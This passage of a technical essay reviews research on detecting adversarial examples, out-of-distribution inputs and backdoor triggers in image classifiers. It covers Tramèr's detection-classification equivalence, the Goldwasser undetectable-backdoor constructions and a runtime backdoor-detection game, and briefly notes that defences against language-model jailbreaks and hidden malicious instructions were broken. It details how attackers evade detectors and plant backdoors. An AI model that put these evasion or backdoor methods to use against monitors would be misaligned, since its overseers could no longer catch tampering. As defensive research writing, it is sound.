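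Two detectors relied on statistical tests. One tested whether two sets of images came from the same distribution. It couldn't distinguish 100 altered digits from clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images. The other was the kernel density score of Feinman and colleagues, which relies on altered images having a lower density than their originals. Carlini and Wagner looked for the closest adversarial example to each CIFAR-10 image and found that 80% of the time it had a higher density than the original. The low densities that Feinman and colleagues measured therefore seem to be a feature of their attack, which kept altering images after the label flipped, and not of adversarial examples in general.

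The last two detectors changed the image or the network. One blurred the image, which restored the correct label for 80% of altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. But blurring is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network, and the longer network was no harder to attack. The other, Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty test, uses dropout and was the most successful of the ten. It caught 75% of altered digits and 95% of altered CIFAR-10 images when the attacker ignored it.

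The dropout detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They worked out why the attack had failed, reformulated it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked partly robust.

### How far the images had to move

An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it entirely, so the success rate alone is not very informative. Carlini and Wagner therefore also measured the size of the change using $\ell_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing 100 of them by 0.1 gives a distance of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01} = 1$. Another common measure, $\ell_\infty$ distance, is the largest change to any single value, which is 0.1 in this example.

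A good detector would force an informed attacker to make changes that people notice. These are the average $\ell_2$ distances that the attacker with perfect knowledge needed:

| Detector | Images | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
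| Kernel density | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

People begin to notice changes to an MNIST digit at distances near 3.7. On CIFAR-10, the changes needed to fool each detector stayed invisible to people, even though the dropout detector required changes about five times as large. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one of the ten detectors they did not completely break.

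Keeping the parameters secret helped very little. An attacker who doesn't know them can train a similar detector on other data, attack that copy, and use the resulting images against the real detector. For the detector on the inner layers, 84% of these images also worked on the real detector, and 98% did when the attacker made somewhat larger changes. For kernel density, the attacker could build a copy with 5% of the training data, and the attack needed no larger changes than before.

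Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. Each detector had picked up a side effect of particular attacks or a particular dataset. They recommend that designers test against strong attacks and attackers who know the detector, test on more than handwritten digits, and report false positive rates along with detection rates.

Many designers didn't follow this advice, and later re-evaluations broke many more detectors, including feature squeezing. The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates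 near zero.

### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that the two tasks are almost equally hard if computing time is unlimited. This is a more general reason to doubt new detectors than the failure of earlier ones, which doesn't prove that the next will fail. Researchers had turned to detection partly because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly, since a detector only needs to flag that something is wrong.

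Let $d$ be a measure of distance between images, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance an attacker may move an image. The detector is a classifier that can also reject its input. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image $\hat{x}$ with $d(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$, either rejects $\hat{x}$ or labels it correctly. Requiring a correct label on $x$ rules out a detector that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier is robust on $x$ if it correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Robust accuracy is the share of clean images on which the detector or classifier is robust.

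The theorem states that a detector with a given robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier handles an image $\hat{x}$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for some $x'$ that the detector accepts, and use the label of $x'$.
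3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ of a stop sign, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label given to $\hat{x}$ must be "stop", because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 is bound to find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may come across a different image $x'$ first. But by the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

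$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of the original stop sign, where the detector either rejects an image or labels it correctly. It didn't reject $x'$, so the label is "stop". The classifier therefore correctly labels every $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, and the same argument applies to every image on which the detector is robust. Accuracy on clean images can't fall either, because the classifier copies every label the detector gives.

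A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. A stop sign image is at position 0 on a line, and the detector is robust up to distance 4. If the attacker moves the image to 2, a search within distance 2 covers positions 0 to 4, which include the original and are all within the detector's robust range. If the attacker moves it to 3, the search has to extend at least 3 in each direction to be sure of reaching 0. It then also covers positions between 4 and 6, where the detector might accept an image with the wrong label.

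### The converse, and error-correcting codes

Tramèr also proves that, in the other direction, a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$. The detector runs the classifier on the input $\hat{x}$, then searches for an image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects $\hat{x}$. Otherwise it uses the classifier's label for $\hat{x}$.

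Suppose the classifier is robust on a stop sign $x$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$, so that it labels every image within that distance "stop". The detector therefore accepts $x$. Now suppose an attacker changes $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ to get $\hat{x}$, and the detector accepts $\hat{x}$ too. Every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ must then have the same label as $\hat{x}$. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both, so its label is "stop", and the label of $\hat{x}$ must also be "stop".

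Tramèr states this for any distance measure, but the proof requires a midpoint between two images, which doesn't exist under every measure. With $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ distance, the average of the two images is a midpoint. If distance is the number of changed pixels, two images that differ in three pixels have no midpoint, because an image within 1.5 of one differs from it in at most one pixel, and therefore differs from the other in at least two.

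Unlike the first theorem, the converse also lowers accuracy on clean images. If a classifier is right about 90% of clean images but robust on only 60%, the detector built from it accepts and correctly labels only 60%. It rejects the other 30% that the classifier gets right, because the classifier labels a nearby image differently.

Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. To correct the error, the receiver picks the closer valid message, which works for one flipped digit (010 becomes 000) but not for two (a "no" that arrives as 011 becomes 111). In Tramèr's analogy, the clean image is the valid message, the attacker's alteration is the noise, and the search in step 2 is the receiver's search for a nearby valid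 message.

By the first theorem, results that hold for every robust classifier, however slow, also apply to detectors. For example, on certain tasks a classifier provably can't be both highly accurate on clean inputs and highly robust, so a detector for those tasks faces the same trade-off at twice the distance.

### Checking whether a detector's results are plausible

Reviewers can use the theorem to assess a new detector without breaking it. They can convert the detector's claimed results into results for a classifier and compare these with the results of the best known classifiers.

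Suppose a paper had claimed in 2022 that a CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 90% when every pixel value could change by up to 4 steps out of 255. Readers would have been suspicious, because the best known figure without extra training data was about 79%. A claim of 90% for a detector at 8 steps might have seemed less remarkable, but the theorem implies that such a detector could be turned into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 steps, if computing time is ignored.

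Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Few of their designers had reported robust accuracy, so he usually estimated it by subtracting three error rates from 100%: clean images misclassified, clean images wrongly flagged, and altered images missed. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, wrongly flagged up to 20%, and missed up to 19% of altered images at an $\ell_2$ distance of 4. Its robust accuracy would therefore be at least 56%, while the best classifier known reached only 10% at a distance of 2.

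In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 detectors, including three whose methods appeared earlier. The last column gives the best results Tramèr had for classifiers at half the distance.

| Detector | Distance | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and others, 2019 | 2.9 ($\ell_2$) | at least 75% | 30% |
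| Feinman and colleagues | 2.7 ($\ell_2$) | at least 43% | 36% |
| NIC | 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 96% | 85% |
| Lee and colleagues | 20/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and others, 2019 | 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | at least 66% | 79% |

If the claim in the first row were correct, someone with enough computing time could build a classifier with a robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 1.45, while the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The last row is one of the two exceptions, because its claim is no better than what classifiers had already achieved. The claim could still be false, since a plausible detector can be broken.

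The good results reported for one detector on handwritten digits, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 8.9, could not have been true. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed to change an image that much can often turn a 3 into a genuine 8.

Most of these designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr reads their results as claims about every attack within the given distance. This is slightly unfair to designers who explicitly assumed an attacker unaware of the detector, because catching certain known attacks doesn't imply anything about robust classification. Still, those designers' results don't show that their detectors are secure against an informed attacker. The check identifies results from which people have concluded more than the experiments could support.

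### Limits of the theorem

The constructed classifier is too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can move by up to 4 steps either way, there are up to $9^{3072}$ images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. No known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted image. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast robust detector without a fast robust classifier, and Tramèr considers an efficient version of the construction implausible.

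Tramèr argues that the implied classifiers would still be surprising, because nobody knows how to make image classifiers more robust by spending more computing time on each image. The obstacle seems to be a lack of data. The best robust classifiers come from adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Tramèr acknowledges that this evidence isn't conclusive.

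A more recent result weakens the argument a little. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any defender who publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and specially constructed tasks where an input can have many valid answers, so the result may not extend to photographs of signs. But the slow classifier also does its extra work after seeing the input, so we can no longer assume that such work never helps.

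The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of adjoining pixels covered, does not. Suppose one 32-by-32 image differs from a second by a five-by-five patch in the top left corner, and the second differs from a third by a five-by-five patch in the bottom right. Each of these distances is 25. But a single square patch that turns the first image into the third has to cover all 1,024 pixels, far more than the sum of 50. The proof relies on adding the two distances, so it fails for this measure. It is therefore also unclear how far the proof applies to backdoor triggers, many of which are patches.

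### Detectors with mathematical guarantees

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within a given distance can succeed on a particular image. If the proofs are correct, the share of images with such a proof, called certified robust accuracy, can't overstate the defence's robustness. Tramèr compared the best certified classifier he knew of with a recent certified detector, both on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ distance. The classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

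This is almost exactly what the theorems predict. Being able to reject an image lets the defender tolerate changes about twice as large, but doesn't seem to help much beyond that. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a very slow classifier could certify its answers by checking every nearby image. Slow certified classifiers that do better than current ones wouldn't be surprising.

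New detectors continue to appear, some with more carefully limited claims. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) requires the defender to specify an $\ell_2$ distance in advance and gives formal guarantees only for a certified subset of inputs within that distance. For standard pretrained models, the only evidence that the detector rejects successful attacks is experimental.

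*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports detection rates of 84% to 90% against attackers who know the detector's design but not a secret string of bits that it uses. Assuming that the string stays secret is not unreasonable, since cryptographic systems also depend on secret keys, but an attacker without it is weaker than one with perfect knowledge. The designers' own attacks lowered the detection rate without using the string, and someone else may find a better attack.

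### Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

The theorem doesn't cover the cow in front of the sign reader, because none of the classifier's 43 labels is correct for a cow. But the practical problem is much the same, because small changes to the pixels can make a cow look normal to the detector, or make a real stop sign look so abnormal that the car discards it.

In 2020, *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* reported that leading OOD detectors could fail catastrophically under both kinds of attack. It proposed a remedy called ALOE, which trains the classifier on altered normal images and altered OOD images. Two years later, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, re-tested ALOE and other defences with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They trained the detectors on CIFAR-10 and averaged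 the results over eight OOD datasets. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Detector | Nothing altered | Normal images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE, with maximum softmax probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD, their own detector | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

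The first two rows use a vision transformer, a type of image network. The Mahalanobis score separated normal images from OOD images nearly perfectly when neither set was altered. When the attacker altered both sets, it rated every normal image as more suspicious than every OOD image. The defender can't fix this by reversing the score, because the detector would then be almost always wrong about unaltered images. Nearly all the earlier defences also did worse than chance when both sets were altered.

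Some of these defences had looked robust because their designers had tested them against weak attacks. OSAD's designers had altered images to change the classifier's label, without trying to change the detector's score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.813 under that kind of attack, but 0.544 when they targeted the score. Other designers had allowed only tiny changes, such as 1/255, or had altered only the OOD images.

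ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) extracts features with an adversarially trained network and uses a second network to separate normal features from abnormal ones. The second network learns from altered normal images, altered photographs of food, and artificial OOD features that a third network generates. Under attack, ATD had an AUROC of 0.693, much better than the other detectors, but only 0.553 with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. In 2024, Mirzaei and Mathis claimed that their detector raised robust detection performance from 37.8% to 80.1%, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

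Both of these detectors require special training. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a detector called ROSS that works with an existing classifier. It makes 25 copies of the image with random noise and computes an ordinary OOD score for each, where a high score means normal. It then takes the median score $m$ and the median distance $\sigma$ of the scores from $m$. The scores of OOD images tend to vary more, so ROSS rewards stability, but only for images that already look fairly normal:

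$$S = \min(t, m) + \max(0, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the value that 95% of clean images exceed, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. As a made-up example, suppose $t$ is 0.8. An image with a median of 0.9 scores 1.4 if $\sigma$ is 0.01, but only 1.0 if $\sigma$ is 0.05. An image with a median of 0.6 scores 0.6 however stable it is.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, five common scores had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.18 when the attacker altered OOD images by up to 8/255 to make them look normal. Adding ROSS to four of these scores raised their AUROCs to between 0.51 and 0.59, only slightly better than chance. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the AUROCs with ROSS stayed below chance, at 0.38 to 0.45.

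More noise makes ROSS harder to manipulate but worse at detection. With the weakest noise that Stoica and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, one version had an AUROC of 0.91 on unaltered images and 0.19 under attack. With the standard amount, it had 0.85 and 0.54. With the strongest, it had 0.59 and 0.50, so the attack did little damage partly because the detector was already close to chance on unaltered images.

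These attacks targeted the underlying score, not ROSS as a whole. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack on the complete detector, using five noisy copies and changes of up to 4/255, and found it slightly less effective. They explain that the noise makes it harder to tell which changes to the image will help the attack. But an attacker who knows the whole detector can still use the simpler attack, so the attack on the complete detector, which did worse, can't be the strongest one available.

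## Whether the same argument applies to triggers

The failure of adversarial-example detectors gives some reason to expect that trigger detectors will also fail against informed attackers. The argument has three premises:

1. Detectors measure a property that the attack doesn't need.
2. An attacker who knows about the detector can remove that property cheaply.
3. The attacker can search for a way past the detector after the defender has fixed it.

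Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density for CIFAR-10 fits all three. Backdoor triggers fit less well, because the attacker carries out most of the attack before the defender chooses a detector.

### What a backdoor needs in order to work

A backdoored model only has to give the wrong answer when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. Qi and colleagues showed that it can do this even when its representations of triggered and clean inputs can't be told apart. The trigger also doesn't have to keep working when the input is blended with other images, since source-specific triggers evade STRIP and still work on the classes the attacker cares about. Detectors that rely on these properties have much the same weakness as the adversarial example detectors Carlini and Wagner broke.

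Other properties are harder for the attacker to give up. A trigger is of little use unless it works on many inputs. The model must also have learned to respond to the trigger, so its weights differ from those of a clean model. The defender can therefore look for evidence in the model as well as the input.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, do this without reconstructing the trigger. The defender makes two copies of the suspect model and trains each a little further on a small set of clean images, 2,000 in the main experiments. One copy, which they call the backdoor expert, is trained with deliberately wrong labels. It soon loses its accuracy on clean images but still gives triggered images the attacker's label, presumably because its new training images don't contain the trigger. The other copy is trained with correct labels, which preserve its normal behaviour and tend to weaken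 the backdoor.

Let $\tilde{y}$ be the label that the original model gives to an input $x$. The detector compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the same label:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{correct labels}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}$$

A low score is suspicious. Suppose a stop sign has a Post-it on it, and the original model labels it "speed limit". If the expert gives that label a probability of 0.9 and the other copy gives it 0.3, the score is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. For a clean stop sign, the expert might give "stop" a probability of 0.02 and the other copy might give it 0.97, so the score would be 48.5.

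On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.990 across 12 backdoor attacks, and its lowest was 0.961. In the same tests, SCALE-UP averaged 0.835 and STRIP 0.702. But the detector needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With only 200 clean images, its AUROC against one attack fell to about 0.90.

A backdoor doesn't have to survive training on wrong labels, so an attacker could try to make it depend on the model's normal abilities. In an all-to-all attack, for example, the trigger shifts every class to the one before it, so the model has to recognise the true class to give the wrong answer. A copy that has forgotten the classes should lose this backdoor too. The AUROC fell only to 0.955, however. For three other attacks designed to tie the backdoor to normal behaviour, it was between 0.975 and 0.996. For natural triggers in clean models, it was 0.923.

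### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker who evades an adversarial-example detector has to make larger changes to the image. For a backdoor attacker, evasion may have other drawbacks, such as a trigger that works less often or a model that is less accurate on clean inputs. How large these drawbacks are depends on how much of the training the attacker controls. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples has to influence the model's representations indirectly, while one who trains the model can include the detector's score in the training objective and so shape the representations the detector will later use.

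An attacker who can shape a network's representations has much more power than one who can only alter an input. Carlini and Wagner had to work with whatever scores the network gave, but a backdoor attacker can change what the scores mean. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) applied this to OOD detection by poisoning the training data of a classifier whose maximum softmax probability serves as the detector's score. Some triggers make OOD inputs look normal, while others make normal inputs look OOD.

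On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the detector had an AUROC of 0.841 without triggers and 0.023 with them. On the celebrity photographs of PubFig, the two figures were 0.979 and 0.027. The detector therefore ranked nearly every pair of triggered inputs in the wrong order. Seven backdoor defences raised the AUROC with triggers on Cityscapes to 0.158 at most.

Taghavi and Mirzaei's results only partly support their claim that ordinary backdoors, which are designed to change the label, do little damage to OOD detection. With nine such attacks on Cityscapes, the AUROC on triggered inputs was between 0.44 and 0.60, which is far better than 0.023 but still about chance. A defender shouldn't rely on a suspect model's OOD score to catch triggers in that model. If the OOD detector were trained separately on trusted data, the attacker at least couldn't tamper with its training.

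### Changing the trigger after training

Unlike an attacker who only alters inputs, a backdoor attacker has to commit to a model before the defender chooses a detector, collects reference data and sets a threshold. After that, the attacker can respond only by changing the inputs. If the backdoor responded only to the exact trigger used in training, the attacker would have no other triggers to search for.

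A trigger that differs from the training one can also work. Xie and colleagues tried two such changes against their own detector. Making the trigger fainter reduced its success rate to 51.6% but barely affected detection, with an AUROC of 0.984. They then computed a new trigger that minimized the backdoor expert's response. It worked on 73.5% of images and lowered the AUROC to 0.870, whereas an unmodified patch trigger had worked every time, with an AUROC of 1.00. Searching for a new trigger after training therefore helped the attacker evade the detector, but only partly, and the attack succeeded less often.

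A better attack might well do more. The detector's designers ran these tests themselves, and Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector also made that detector look partly robust. Xie and colleagues claim no certified guarantee.

Feng, Su and colleagues (*Lilith*, 2026) measured how far a trigger can change between training and use. They poisoned the training data with one trigger, then tested a family of other triggers the model had never seen. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the new triggers worked at least 90% of the time on average in all 25 combinations of five datasets and five networks. With 1% poisoned, the averages ranged from 92.9% to 99.9%.

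Feng and colleagues explain this through the model's representations. A new trigger works if it gives images nearly the same representation as the training trigger did, even if the two look different. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by choosing triggers in several ways:

| Triggers at the time of use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The training trigger | 99.5% |
| New, from a generator trained to match its representation | 97.1% |
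| New, random, kept only if the representation was similar | 93.5% |
| New, random, from the same restricted set of patterns | 75.0% |
| New, from outside that set | 10.1% |

With ten classes, 10.1% is about chance level. The attacker can therefore change the trigger's appearance but not its effect on the representation, because training has fixed that effect.

This restriction should help a defender who works with representations. Defences that changed the model's representations did reduce the success of the new triggers more than defences that cleaned the input, though they often lowered clean accuracy more too. But Beatrix, which compares representations, detected the triggered images with near-chance accuracy, as did SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC. The triggered images may lie close to one another and still be hard to separate from clean ones. Feng and colleagues didn't choose their triggers to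 evade any particular detector, so triggers that were also optimised against one might be even harder to detect.

### Why Tramèr's theorem does not carry over

Tramèr's method for turning a robust detector into a robust classifier works only if the detector rejects or correctly labels every image within a given distance of a clean one.

A trigger detector is supposed to catch images that contain the trigger, and it may accept an ordinary adversarial example. The search in Tramèr's proof could therefore start from a rejected stop sign and end at an accepted image with the wrong label. The proof also needs the triangle inequality, which fails for patches. A trigger that covers the whole image can also change the image by a large distance.

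We could try to repair the proof by replacing "every image within a certain distance" with "every image that contains the trigger". The classifier would then have to recover the original image from a rejected one. That requires knowing what the trigger does to an image, and a defender who knew that would not need the theorem.

Tramèr's check on published results therefore doesn't apply to trigger detectors. An AUROC of 0.99 for triggers doesn't imply that an implausibly good classifier exists, but this doesn't make the figure trustworthy.

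### Filtering poisoned training data

A similar equivalence does hold for training data. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, consider an attacker who adds mislabelled examples with a trigger to the training set, such as spam emails that contain a special character and have the label "not spam". They compare two tasks:

- In backdoor filtering, the defender removes enough of the poisoned examples that training on the rest produces a robust classifier. Robust here means that the classifier gives the right label whichever of the allowed triggers an attacker adds.
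- In robust generalization, the defender has to produce such a classifier from the contaminated data by any method.

A defender who can filter out the poisoned examples can also produce a robust classifier by training on the remaining examples to minimise the error under the worst allowed trigger. Manoj and Blum prove this for training sets in which at most a third of the examples are poisoned.

Conversely, a robust classifier can help filter the training set. It classifies the email containing the special character as spam, which contradicts the email's given label, so the defender can delete that email. For this direction, the theorem requires a learning method that tolerates twice the share of poisoned examples that the filter must handle. The two tasks are therefore only nearly equivalent, and Manoj and Blum attribute the gap to their analysis. The equivalence concerns how much data each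 task needs, and it extends to computing time if the defender has a fast way to minimise the worst-case error.

Manoj and Blum also work out when this kind of backdoor is possible. Suppose the images are handwritten digits whose border pixels are always zero. Many classifiers then agree on every clean digit but differ on images with a bright border pixel, so an attacker can choose among them without affecting clean accuracy. They call this freedom "memorization capacity". For a linear classifier with $d$ features and clean data that vary in only $s$ directions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. If the capacity for the allowed triggers is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed.

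These results concern training data, so a runtime detector can't use them in the same way. A robust classifier's prediction can differ from the label on a poisoned training example, but a photograph that arrives at runtime has no label to compare. Manoj and Blum also assume that the defender knows the full set of allowed triggers.

### Backdoors that nobody can find by inspecting the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be found in a finished model by any efficient method. They give two main constructions, each of which assumes the defender has a different level of access.

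If the defender can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs, an attacker can put a backdoor in any model with a digital signature scheme, cryptography that proves who sent a message. The model gives the attacker's answer only if the input contains a valid signature. Someone without the secret key can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs can't make a new one.

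The other construction works against a defender who can see every weight and all the training data, but it applies only to specific learning methods. The main one, random Fourier features, computes a list of features of the form

$$\cos\left(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\right)$$

and learns a weight for each. The sign of the weighted sum determines which of two labels the input gets. The vectors $g$ are random numbers, and training doesn't change them. An honest trainer draws them from a normal distribution. The attacker instead draws them so that $g \cdot k$ is always close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5, for some secret vector $k$. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which turns a feature of 0.8 into about −0.8. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the model gives the other label.

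Anyone who could efficiently distinguish the attacker's vectors from honest ones could also solve the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because a solution would solve hard problems about lattices. The attacker follows the training method exactly, apart from the choice of random numbers.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries, so it doesn't require special cryptographic software. They ran statistical tests on the vectors and the model's behaviour and found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. This result is consistent with the theory but can't confirm it, because the proof covers every efficient test and they tried only a few. They didn't reproduce the argument that connects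 the backdoor to the hard problem.

Few people use random Fourier features when a deep network would work. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to any training procedure, if an obfuscation step follows it. These results do not show that an ordinary backdoor in an ordinary deep network is undetectable.

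The result also affects adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an attacker found an undetectable backdoor for that method. The attacker could then supply a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, even though the attacker could compute an adversarial example for every input. In such a model, the triggered inputs are adversarial examples.

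Runtime detection avoids part of the problem, because the proofs apply to a defender who has the model but no triggered input. In the random-features model, the triggered input is $x + k$, and a defender who has only the model can't efficiently find $k$. But a defender who also had a triggered input and its original could subtract the original to get $k$, then check whether $g \cdot k$ is close to a half-integer for every $g$. If it were, that would be overwhelming evidence of a backdoor. Even without the originals, if the attacker had picked them at random, the average of many triggered inputs minus the average of clean ones would be close to $k$.

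Goldwasser and colleagues propose a runtime defence that adds random noise to every input before the model classifies it, without trying to detect anything. The noise can mask the attacker's change, but the defender has to know roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and masking it might then take so much noise that the model can't classify clean inputs correctly.

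### A game about runtime detection

Christiano and colleagues cite undetectable backdoors as the reason they study detection at runtime. Their game gives the defender both the model and the suspicious input. The functions in it output only 0 or 1, so rejecting an answer also reveals the correct one. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start, and the game proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of clean inputs and an original function $f$ from an agreed class $\mathcal{F}$, for example all decision trees up to a certain size.
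2. A random draw from $D$ becomes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$. (This $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not a distance as in Tramèr's theorem.)
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender can inspect the whole function, draw more inputs from $D$ and see the function's output on each. The defender then accepts or rejects.

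The defender wins by accepting $f$ or rejecting $f^*$, and wins automatically if $f^*$ violates the rules. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against every attacker.

The order of the first three moves matters. Consider the functions on 20-bit inputs that output 1 on exactly one of the roughly one million inputs and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see the trigger $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they would choose an $f$ that outputs 1 only on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 only on some other random input, so the attack would remove an exception that $f$ already had. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender would receive a random input and a function with its single 1 in a random place, and could only guess.

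If the attacker has to choose $f$ first, the defender almost always wins. The random trigger will almost certainly be an input on which $f$ outputs 0, so $f^*$ has to output 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input they received, and will be wrong about once in a million games. If the attacker could choose the trigger, $f$ and $f^*$ would be symmetric in the same way as before, so the game requires a backdoor method that works for a random trigger.

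### How well an unlimited defender can do

The result depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 0 below some threshold on a line and 1 above it have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

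Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any defender can achieve, with unlimited computing time, is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can do well if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

To achieve this, the defender tries to work out what the original function would have answered. Suppose a suspect network decides whether a photograph shows a stop sign, and the defender has received a photograph of a sign on a wet street. The voting defence has three steps:

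1. Draw a limited number of random clean photographs, label them with the suspect network, and use these examples to predict the label of the suspicious photograph.
2. Repeat this many times with new photographs.
3. Reject the photograph if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspect network's own answer.

The predictions can be right even though the labels come from a backdoored network, because that network differs from the original on very few photographs and a small sample will usually contain none of them. A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate, but it would also be more likely to include a wrong label. The proof uses about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ photographs per sample, so each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of containing a wrong label, and the vote corrects for the resulting errors.

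With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 photographs. A prediction from correctly labelled examples is then wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 98.5% of games. About 920 votes are enough to bring the risk of too many samples containing wrong labels down to 1%.

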